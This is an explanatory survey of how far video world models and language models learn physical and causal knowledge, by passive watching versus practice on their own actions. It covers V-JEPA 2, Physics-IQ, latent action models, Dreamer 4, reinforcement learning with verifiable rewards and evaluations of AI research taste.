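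## What video models learn from watching

People rarely write down what everyone can see, such as how a towel folds or how far a cup slides when nudged. Video records these details in enormous quantities, but usually without an explanation of what caused what. Robots need this kind of knowledge, so many researchers have studied how much of it a network can learn by watching.

### Predicting frames and predicting summaries

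Many video models learn to generate future frames. During training, a program adds random noise to recorded frames, and the network learns to recover the originals. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. It has to fill in every detail, including unpredictable ones.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, predict a summary of missing data. Meta's video version, V-JEPA, has an encoder that turns video into lists of numbers and a predictor that estimates these numbers, rather than the pixels, for hidden parts of a clip. The encoder can reduce the predictor's error by keeping predictable information, such as the path of a moving object, and dropping unpredictable details. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the position of each blade of grass in a field as an example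 of such a detail.

The encoder could also make prediction trivial by giving every clip the same numbers. To prevent this, a second copy of the encoder produces the targets, and its weights are a slow-moving average of the first copy's. LeJEPA, whose theorem an earlier section covers, prevents it differently.

### The case for watching and the case against

LeCun, who co-wrote "V-JEPA 2", wants machines to learn about the world and how to act in it mostly by observation. Video is plentiful, while recordings that include a robot's actions are scarce and expensive. According to *A Survey* (2025), he also argues that people build internal models from what they see. But he doesn't expect passive forecasts to be enough for acting. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes his proposal as a world model that should predict what would follow from imagined sequences of actions.

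*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes both sides of the debate over whether models can learn physics by predicting video. Supporters argue that a network can't predict the next frame without learning how objects move and that they fall down instead of up. Critics reply that a network that only watches can't intervene and see what happens, so it can hardly tell causes from correlations.

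In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) bases the critics' point on the limits of observational data and adds that a summary can be good enough for prediction but not for control. Suppose a film shows a lamp and two light switches that nobody touches. A summary that treats the switches as interchangeable is enough to predict the film perfectly, but a robot needs information about which switch controls the lamp to turn it on.

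Video contains many interventions, because people in it push, drop and pour things. It shows the hand, the contact and the movement that follows, but usually not the force, the weight the person felt or what the person was trying to do. These missing facts can confound a model's estimate of what an action does. Suppose people lift light boxes with one hand and heavy boxes with two, and heavy boxes rise more slowly. A model that can't tell the boxes' weight from the video would learn that adding a second hand slows a box down.

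*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why logs from robots and simulators are often better than videos of people. The logs can record the actions and everything the controller based them on, which leaves no hidden confounder. With videos of people, a program first has to infer the actions, and its mistakes carry over into the world model.

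### Tests of physical understanding

In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulations of simple shapes that moved steadily, collided or fell along a curved path. The generators were almost perfect within the range of speeds and sizes they had trained on and much worse outside it, and larger networks and more data didn't fix this. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, and they matched colour before shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator could turn a blue ball into a blue square.

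Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 real scenarios, such as a falling row of dominoes, each filmed twice from three angles. They gave commercial and research video generators up to three seconds of video, or a single frame, and had them generate the next five seconds. The score depends on where, when and how much things move, and on how closely the pixels match the real video. It is scaled so that two real recordings of the same event would score 100%, since some variation between them is unavoidable. The best model scored 29.5%, and realistic-looking videos were no more likely to be physically right. Models given only a single frame were at a disadvantage, because one frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

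Scores have risen since then, although the scale has changed. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) improved the benchmark's text prompts, removed false signs of movement and changed how the scores are combined. In November 2026, *K2V* (2026) reported a score of 55.0 on the new version, compared with 51.1 for the large version of FLUX 3 and 50.0 for Odyssey 3 Pro. In K2V, a separate planner decides what the scene should look like at chosen moments, and a video model only fills in the movement between them. Its score is therefore weak evidence of what the video model learned about physics from watching. Some developers also optimise their systems directly for this benchmark, so improvements on it may not carry over to other events.

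*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA with a method from infant psychology. The test used pairs of videos that were alike except that one contained something impossible, such as a ball that rolled behind a screen and never came out. Surprise was measured as the difference between the model's prediction and what happened next. V-JEPA's surprise was greater for the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. Guessing would give 50% on each. A model that predicted pixels and two language models that could process video did hardly better than an untrained network, though the language models could only be tested by asking them questions.

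V-JEPA beat chance on IntPhys after training on only 128 hours of video, which is evidence against the idea that a learner must start with built-in knowledge of objects. On GRASP, a smaller version correctly judged whether objects had proper support in 98% of pairs, but it did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. The researchers suspect that the model received too few frames per second to follow these events.

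### What if something had been different?

Spotting an impossible event and continuing a video plausibly are both at the level of seeing. To choose an action, a model has to predict how the future would differ if something changed. Physics-IQ could be used to test this, because one of its domino rows has a rubber duck in the middle that stops the dominoes beyond it from falling.

One part of the score divides the area where both the real and the generated video show movement by the area where either does. Suppose a model always generates a video in which all ten dominoes fall, although the duck should keep the last five standing. It scores 1 without the duck and about 0.5 with it, or 0.75 on average, even though the duck makes no difference in its videos. A what-if test would score the difference between the video with the duck and the one without it.

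A text prompt can also make a model appear to have learned something it hasn't. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the model has learned how apples move, or just because the prompt mentioned falling. Physics-IQ's descriptions avoid revealing what happens next, but the prompts in ordinary demonstrations of video generators may reveal it.

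In *Climbing the Ladder of Causation with Counterfactual World Modeling*, Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the effects of interventions using a model trained only on YouTube clips. During training, the model received one frame and a tenth of the next, and filled in the rest. The researchers then took a single picture, shifted a few small patches of an object and had the model predict the next frame. The whole object moved in the predicted frame, so the model had learned which parts of a picture belong together.

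They describe the shifted patches as interventions in Pearl's sense, but the edit specifies a result and not what caused it. The model then completes the frame in whatever way best fits its training videos. If those videos showed a barometer beside a window, shifting the needle might lead the model to predict a darker sky. The method works for finding objects because the parts of a solid object move together.

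Newer tests change the scene. *PhysResponse* (2026) applies controlled interventions to video generators. *Motion Without State* (2026) gives nine models a first frame showing a ball on a track, and varies the track's slope and bumps or the surfaces the ball will bounce off. Playing a scene at half speed has the same effect as reducing gravity to a quarter, so the test accepts the wrong speed as long as a single value of gravity explains the ball's motion on slopes and over bumps. The ball also must not rise above its starting height or react to a surface before touching it.

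Video games allow a more direct test, because a person can choose the actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) had a person try 16 tasks in simulations of the building game Minecraft. Each simulation was a world model that generated the next frame from the player's mouse and keyboard input. The player completed five tasks in the large version of a model called Oasis and 14 in the researchers' own model, Dreamer 4. In building tasks, Oasis added large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. People who place a few blocks often go on to build something, so the structures were a plausible continuation, but the player's actions would not have produced them.

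### Inventing codes for unrecorded actions

Dreamer 4 learned from recordings that included the players' input. Most videos on the internet have no such record, so researchers have looked for ways to infer the missing actions. The usual method has three stages, which *Segment to Focus* (2026) describes:

1. One network compares two consecutive frames and summarises the change in a short code, called a latent action. A second network receives the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. Because the code is short, it can't contain the whole second frame, so training pushes it to record only what changed.
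2. The first network assigns a code to every step in the videos. A policy then learns by behaviour cloning to predict the code from the current frame.
3. A small set of recordings with real actions teaches a decoder to translate codes into commands for a particular robot or game.

Google DeepMind's first version of Genie, published in 2024, learned eight codes from videos of platform games, and people could play in the worlds it generated by choosing among these codes. The codes are useful only if they correspond to something the agent controls. According to Hafner and colleagues, the later Genie 3 supports camera movements and one general "interact" button, which are not enough to play Minecraft.

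A code can easily record the wrong change. Suppose that at every step a robot arm moves one unit left or right, while a van outside the window independently moves three units left or right. The code can take only two values, so it can record the direction of the arm or the van, but not both. If it records the arm's direction, the second network's best prediction is that the van stays still, which gives a squared error of 3² = 9. If it records the van's direction, the best prediction is that the arm stays still, which gives a squared error of only 1² = 1. Training to predict the next frame therefore favours a code that records the van's direction.

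*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear version of this problem and connects it to principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The method does not favour changes that an agent can control.

An unseen cause creates the same problem. If a draught slams doors in the videos, a code may come to represent "the door closes". A policy trained on these codes might then choose that code as if it were an action, even though no command to the robot would close the door.

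A few recordings with real actions can help during the first stage too. In the example with the van, suppose the training loss also includes w times the squared error in recovering the arm's true movement from the code. The loss is still 9 for a code for the arm, but it is now 1 + w for a code for the van, so training favours the arm once w is greater than 8. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) describes a method of this kind, called LAOM, and another that replaces the action labels with the direction in which parts of the image move.

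Action labels show which changes accompany the agent's movements, but they don't remove hidden confounders. Even with a perfect label for "uses two hands", a model trained on the videos of people lifting boxes would predict that adding a second hand slows the box down.

### V-JEPA 2 and 62 hours of robot data

Assran and colleagues added recorded actions after passive training instead of inferring actions from video. They trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on over a million hours of internet video, then froze it. Next, they trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. They trained it to estimate the encoder's summary of the next frame from the summary of the current frame and the arm's position and movement.

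The user gives the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, a picture of the goal. The planner tries 800 possible actions in the model and keeps those whose predicted summaries are closest to the summary of the goal picture. It then samples new actions similar to these and repeats the process ten times. The robot makes one movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

The researchers tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a behaviour-cloned model trained on more than a million recorded robot episodes and then on the full version of the same robot dataset. They ran each task ten times in each laboratory, and the table shows the average success rates across the two.

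| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a video-generating model, to the same robot data. Cosmos had trained on 20 million hours of video, but in the one laboratory where they compared the two, it never completed the pick-and-place tasks, while V-JEPA 2-AC completed 80% of them with the cup and 50% with the box. The comparison wasn't quite even, because Cosmos planned with only a tenth as many samples. Even so, it took four minutes to plan each movement, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC.

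These results support LeCun's position, because a model trained on a huge amount of passive video needed few recorded actions to control a robot in a new room. They also fit the critics' position, because the first stage of training didn't teach the model what the arm's movements would do. Even the second stage was passive in the sense used here, since the model learned from recordings of people controlling the arm. The comparison with Octo doesn't show how much the million hours of video contributed, because the two systems also differ in how they choose actions.

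The model still had many limitations. The pick-and-place tasks needed extra pictures of the intermediate steps, because prediction errors build up over longer plans and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The model also had to infer from the image which way "left" or "forward" was for the arm, which was sometimes impossible when the arm's base was out of view. The researchers therefore tried several camera positions to find one that worked well. In one reaching task, the movement the model rated best was in the right direction but only about half the right length.

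The recorded "actions" were also measured changes in the gripper's position, not the commands that the operators gave. If an operator pushed the gripper against something solid, the recorded action would be no movement. A model trained on this data has no direct evidence about commands that the arm fails to carry out.

### Dreamer 4 and diamonds from recordings

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 on a much longer task, getting a diamond in Minecraft. This requires collecting wood and stone, making a series of tools and digging deep underground, and takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Earlier programs had done it after practising in the game, but Dreamer 4 learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play.

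The world model first learned to predict the next frames from earlier frames and the player's input. The researchers then trained it to imitate players on particular tasks and to predict when a task would succeed. Finally, they trained the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model, without any interaction with the real game. This last step adds no new information about Minecraft, but it lets the policy make better use of what the world model has learned.

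Two details of the design prevent the kind of mistake that the expert's hidden knowledge caused in the frog game. A world model trained mainly on recordings of successful mining would predict success too often, so Hafner and colleagues trained their model's predictions on ordinary stretches of play rather than on those they had selected because a task succeeded. They also prevented the current task from directly influencing the predicted frames. Otherwise, the model might predict a diamond because the agent was looking for one.

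In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. A clone that started from a pretrained vision-language model made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. A clone that started from Dreamer 4's own world model did better than the vision-language clone but worse than the full agent, which had also trained inside the world model. VPT, an earlier clone trained on 270,000 hours of online video with inferred actions, rarely got further than making sticks.

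Dreamer 4's success is consistent with the limits on observational data, because the recordings it was trained on included the players' actions, and a player's choices depend mostly on what is on the screen. The players also tried a wide range of actions. What a player remembers can still be a hidden influence, since the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds. The model also predicts the player's inventory unreliably.

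Hafner and colleagues then tested how much of the players' recorded input the world model needed. They trained new versions on all the video but withheld most of the input, and compared the predicted frames with the real ones. With 100 hours of input, the model achieved 85% of the improvement that the full input gave on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another. With ten hours, it achieved 53% and 75%.

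The model's knowledge of actions also transferred to new surroundings. Minecraft has two other worlds, the Nether and the End, that look very different from the main one. When the model saw video of all three but had input only for the main world, it achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement in the other two. Pressing a key to walk forward has much the same effect everywhere, which probably helps. These scores compare predictions with what happened after the actions players chose, so they don't test actions players would never have tried there.

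### Why good forecasts don't guarantee good control

Yu and colleagues distinguish two ways of testing a world model. In an open-loop test, the model predicts the future from a real recording. In a closed-loop test, a policy acts on the model's own predictions, which become the input for the next ones. If a model goes wrong in 1% of steps when it starts from real frames, and never recovers after an error, about 37% of its 100-step predictions will be right at every step. Unfamiliar situations can raise the error rate further, as with cloned policies.

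An open-loop test also measures the wrong probability for planning. It checks P(future | history), which forecasts what people in the recordings would see next, but planning needs P(future | history, do(actions)). Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robot model that generates beautiful videos of a smooth grasp whatever command it receives. It would score well on visual quality but be useless for choosing commands. Predicting a good future and then inferring the action that goes with it does not help either, since this is equivalent to behaviour cloning under the conditions described in an earlier section.

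Planning creates a further problem because a planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, even if the prediction is wrong. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans. The model is exactly right about 990 of them, none of which works more than 60% of the time. It predicts certain success for the other ten, which always fail. The model's average error is only 0.01, but the planner always picks one of the ten. Yu and colleagues call the difference between the chosen plan's predicted and actual success the exploitability gap, and here it is 1, the largest possible value.

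Published benchmarks already show that the models that make better-looking videos aren't always more useful. WorldArena scores models on 16 aspects of video quality and on how well they help with planning, policy training and policy evaluation, and the two sets of scores rank the models differently. RoboWM-Bench turns generated videos into robot actions and finds that video quality doesn't reliably predict whether the actions work. Yet among roughly 40 papers on using world models for decisions, Yu and colleagues found essentially none that reported an exploitability gap.

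They recommend that even a small study with a real robot try different actions, returning the robot and objects to the same starting position each time, and check whether the model predicted how the results differed. They also recommend carrying out the plans the model rates most highly, since those are the most likely to be rated well because of its mistakes.

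## What training on a model's own actions adds

Someone has to carry out a plan to discover that the planner overrated it. Language models routinely get this kind of correction during the reinforcement learning that follows training on text prediction. Because the leading models of 2026 have had this second stage of training, they are poor evidence about purely passive learning.

### How the loop works

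Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual method for problems whose answers a program can check. One round goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several answers, often eight. It picks each word partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A checking program gives an answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
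3. The training program compares each reward with the average for that problem, then adjusts the network to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The updated model writes the next set of answers.

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, has the model answer the same problem several times, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every answer counts for zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns least from the hardest problems.

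When a model can use tools, some of its output is commands. A program runs them and adds the results to the model's input before it writes more. A model that changes one line of code and reruns the tests has done an experiment on that code. It can also try a step in a proof checker or click a link on a web page. The model's choices depend only on its input and on chance, so unlike the expert's choices in the frog game, they can't carry hidden information. But the data cover only what the model tries, and nearly all of it concerns software and mathematics rather than physical events, such as how far a cup slides when nudged.

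Robots can learn from their own trials too, but slowly. In the plug-and-socket task described earlier, Guo and colleagues also tried a reinforcement-learning method called HIL-SERL. After two hours of demonstrations and then practice on the real robot, the method succeeded in only one of 30 trials.

### Identical data, with one learner in charge

The cleanest way to measure what acting adds is to give two learners the same data but let only one of them choose the actions. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) did this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapting Held and Hein's kitten experiment. Two networks of the same design learned Atari games from the same recorded moves in the same order. The passive network had a record of every action, which the carried kitten lacked, but it still played much worse than the active network in all but the easiest games.

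Both networks learned to estimate the long-run reward of each possible move, then played the move with the highest estimate. If the active network overrates a move that rarely occurs in the recordings, it will try the move, get a poor result and lower its estimate. The passive network keeps the same kind of error and acts on it when it plays. The gap between the networks shrank when the active one made more random moves, which improves coverage. It also shrank substantially when the passive network produced 10% to 20% of its own training data, and disappeared at 50%. As in DAgger, the learner's own mistakes then enter the data.

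The data were identical, so neither their quantity nor their content can explain the gap. But the result applies to learners that compare every possible move, including moves that are rare in the data. A model that copies common moves is less likely to stray from the recorded play. Ostrovski and colleagues also note that others had successfully trained passive game players on much larger and more varied sets of recordings, and Dreamer 4 later learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone.

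### New abilities or more reliable ones?

For language models, researchers usually compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The success rate on the first try nearly always rises. Researchers also give the model many tries at each problem to test whether it can now solve problems it couldn't solve before. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 tries.

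Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on the first try while lowering its success rate over many tries. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of tries and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of tries and never solves B. Averaged over the two problems, its success rate on the first try rises from 16% to 45%, but its success rate within 256 tries falls from almost 100% to 50%.

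Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The reinforcement-trained models solved more problems when they had a few tries at each, but the base models solved more when they had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 tries. To check whether lucky guesses had inflated such scores, the researchers read the answers to 25 of the hardest school-level questions that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of them, and the trained one to 23. In this comparison, reinforcement training mostly made existing abilities more reliable, while passive training on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve.

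Some researchers reply that the training was too short. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, cite ProRL, a prolonged training method that brought large gains on synthetic puzzles that base models handled badly. But longer training alone isn't enough. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over the same problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, success on the first try rose from 37.3% to 37.7% on two harder benchmarks, while success within 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

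They blame the choice of practice problems. A model that gets one answer in eight right is almost certain to succeed within 256 tries, so more practice on that problem can't extend its range, but does make its answers less varied. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times did become solvable during training, while a larger number dropped out. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, success within 256 tries rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (Their version penalises wrong answers outright, so these problems still teach something.)

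A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will fail 256 tries in a row 77% of the time, so some of the problems called "unsolvable" may have been ones the model could already solve, but very rarely. The largest gain from the group's final method, from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 2025 mathematics competition, amounts to three more problems out of 30.

Other results disagree on whether reinforcement training increases or reduces the number of problems a model can solve. The most negative, *What Broke & Why* (2026), reports that success within 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, although the first-try rate rose. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), standard training lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% new ones. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, saw success within 256 tries rise from 94.5% to 96.9%, but they doubt that the model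 learned to reason differently, because probes could detect planted reasoning mistakes in its activations about equally well throughout training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a hybrid that follows the base model except at a small fraction of words, where the reinforcement-trained model chooses. The hybrid solved more problems within 256 tries than the trained model did.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from how hard the practice problems were relative to what the model already knew. Zhang and colleagues could control both because they trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems that needed two to ten steps. Reinforcement learning didn't improve success within 128 tries on problems of that length. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 steps raised success by up to 42 percentage points, both at that length and at 15 to 20 steps. An answer counted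 only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses. Practice that was too easy or too hard brought no such gain, which is expected if a model learns from a problem only when some of its answers succeed and others fail.

Cai and colleagues made very hard problems usable for training by having a stronger model write solutions to 20 of them before each of three rounds of practice. Across five models, this raised average success within 256 tries by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the method includes imitation, the gain can't be attributed to practice alone.

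### Practice and imitation on the same questions

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training directly. They trained a billion-parameter model to predict text and saved copies along the way. They then trained the copies further on the same school-level mathematics questions, by practice, by imitation of written solutions, or by both.

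A model trained on its own attempts solved more questions on the first try than a model trained to imitate one solution per question, but the two solved about the same number within 32 tries. When the imitating model was trained on all the available solutions, about 23 per question, it solved more within 8 or 32 tries. Other people's varied solutions therefore gave the model a wider range of solutions to draw on than its own attempts did. On harder questions, training on its own attempts also did worse relative to imitation until the researchers added mathematical text to the first stage of training.

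Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning straight after text prediction improved success both on the first try and within 32 tries. After imitation training, it improved first-try success but reduced success within 32 tries. They conclude that the imitation stage caused the narrowing seen in earlier studies. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues still found narrowing when they applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 tries, while in Yue and colleagues' study the success curves for the base and trained models often crossed later than that.

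Models trained on the same questions can also get different information. The imitator sees complete solutions, while the practising model finds out only whether its final answers are right, but can make many attempts. Zhang and colleagues instead held computing effort equal and divided it between predicting solutions to the 11-to-14-step problems and practising on them. Spending most of the effort on prediction and a little on practice gave the best first-try results on problems of that length. For problems with 15 to 20 steps, spending most of it on practice worked best, though a mixture still beat practice alone by 10.8 percentage points.

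None of these experiments tests causal knowledge. The answer to a mathematics question follows from the question, so practice can't reveal new facts about the world. The experiments show how practice changes what a model can do with the knowledge it already has.

### The case for experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but won't take it far beyond human ability, and that useful human data are running out in fields such as mathematics and programming. They say agents should instead learn from long streams of their own actions, with rewards based on the measured consequences.

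In their view, human ratings are a poor substitute. Someone who rates a recipe without cooking it can only apply what they already believe about food, so an agent trained on such ratings can't discover a good dish that people underrate. Imitating human reasoning has the same weakness. An agent trained on the thinking of a thousand years ago would have absorbed that period's mistakes about physics, and could have corrected them only by acting and seeing its predictions fail.

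Sutton made the point more sharply that year in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a language model predicts what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that copying people who have a model of the world is not the same as having one.

That fairly describes the training objective, but the objective doesn't determine what a network learns. To predict the next line in a report of an experiment, a model has to predict the result. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network only predicted symbols, yet it could work out the effects of interventions in systems whose worked answers were not in its training data. Sutton's point is strongest where nobody has recorded the results.

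Experience has worked so well for language models because passive training came first, and this is the best reply to Silver and Sutton. A network that starts by producing random words will practically never write a correct proof. If one try in a billion succeeds, a group of eight answers contains a success about once in 125 million problems, and the other groups teach the network nothing. Zhang and colleagues measured how much preparation is enough. They moved their arithmetic problems into a new setting, such as from a zoo to a school, and varied how many of the simplest examples from that setting the model saw during text prediction. Later practice failed to carry the skill over when these examples made up none or 0.1% of the training data, but at 1% it succeeded even on 20-step problems.

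Silver and Sutton's own prominent example fits this reply. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical proofs, began with about 100,000 proofs by people and then generated some 100 million more through practice. They could instead cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, but it had two advantages that a novice in a chemistry laboratory lacks. Even a game between two random players produces a winner, so the program had something to learn from at once, and it could play millions of games in a perfect simulator. The reply is a reason to start with passive training, but it doesn't settle how far a model can get without the second stage.

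### Choosing experiments in AI research

By late 2026, models with both kinds of training could choose some experiments better than specialists. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight research tasks, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results. The same second model always wrote and ran the code, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100, a graphics chip for training AI. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard.

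A model's multiplier is the computing time an expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. A model that takes 20 hours when the expert took 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The multiplier of the best models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. Much of the recent progress has therefore been in reaching good results faster.

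The models still experimented poorly in some ways. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. People also usually changed one thing per experiment, while Fable bundled several training runs together. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions from models and found no component that was new to the research literature, though the human submissions contained none either.

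Another test came close to measuring a causal world model. Models read the description of an experiment, along with earlier results from the same project, and predicted the experiment's score. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that the score wouldn't change and the lowest error that random variation allows.

TasteVal's tasks all give quick, clear feedback, which real research often doesn't. When the researchers hid the scoring method in four tasks, the older Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts had not faced the harder version. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth studying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated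 77% agreement among people.

### A robot that learns from its prompt

A model can also learn from interventions without any change to its weights. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, reached a 99.6% success rate "with prompt engineering alone" on one task from LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated robot tasks. The task was putting a mug into a microwave, and the model succeeded 94.8% of the time before the researchers changed its prompt. They chose this task because π0.5, a specialised robot model, did badly on it.

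Besides instructions, the improved prompt included a record of human corrections. Whenever the robot went wrong during practice, a person took over, and the next prompt listed what the model had been trying to do, where the robot was when the person took over, and where it was when they handed back control. After two or three such corrections, the model largely stopped making that kind of mistake. The success rate for attaching a camera to a tripod, which needs finer movements, rose from 0% to 50%.

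GPT-6 Astra scored 94.8% before any corrections, which suggests that a general model can carry out simple physical tasks if a program turns its chosen positions into movements. But Guo and colleagues had access to the model only through its public interface, so they couldn't tell which part of its training had produced the skill.

### When a causal graph helps an agent

If language models lack causal knowledge of a system, one could give them a causal graph. Song and Cai, who devised the example of the payment and the shipment, tested this in October 2026 on household tasks described in text and on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Their method, CausalCompose, builds the graph from the agent's actions. It records what changes elsewhere in the system after each action and keeps the links that pass a check. Before the agent acts again, the program checks that the necessary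 earlier steps are complete and predicts the action's effects. After the action, it compares the prediction with what happened.

| What the agent receives | Household tasks | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Model learned from observed sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True causal graph | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

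In two of the three settings, agents did worse with the model learned from observed sequences than with no model. The true graph helped a lot in the shop but hardly at all in the household tasks. In a separate customer-service test, highlighting the current goal in the prompt raised the success rate of agents with the true graph from 45% to 75% without any change to the graph, so the agents evidently had causal information that they weren't using.

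CausalCompose combines a graph with checks on each action, so some of its advantage may come from the checks. Song and Cai also warn against treating comparisons that lack confidence intervals as precise rankings. In their simulations, the causal model predicted better than the observational one when a hidden cause influenced both the action and the result, but this advantage fell by about half as the action revealed more about the hidden cause.
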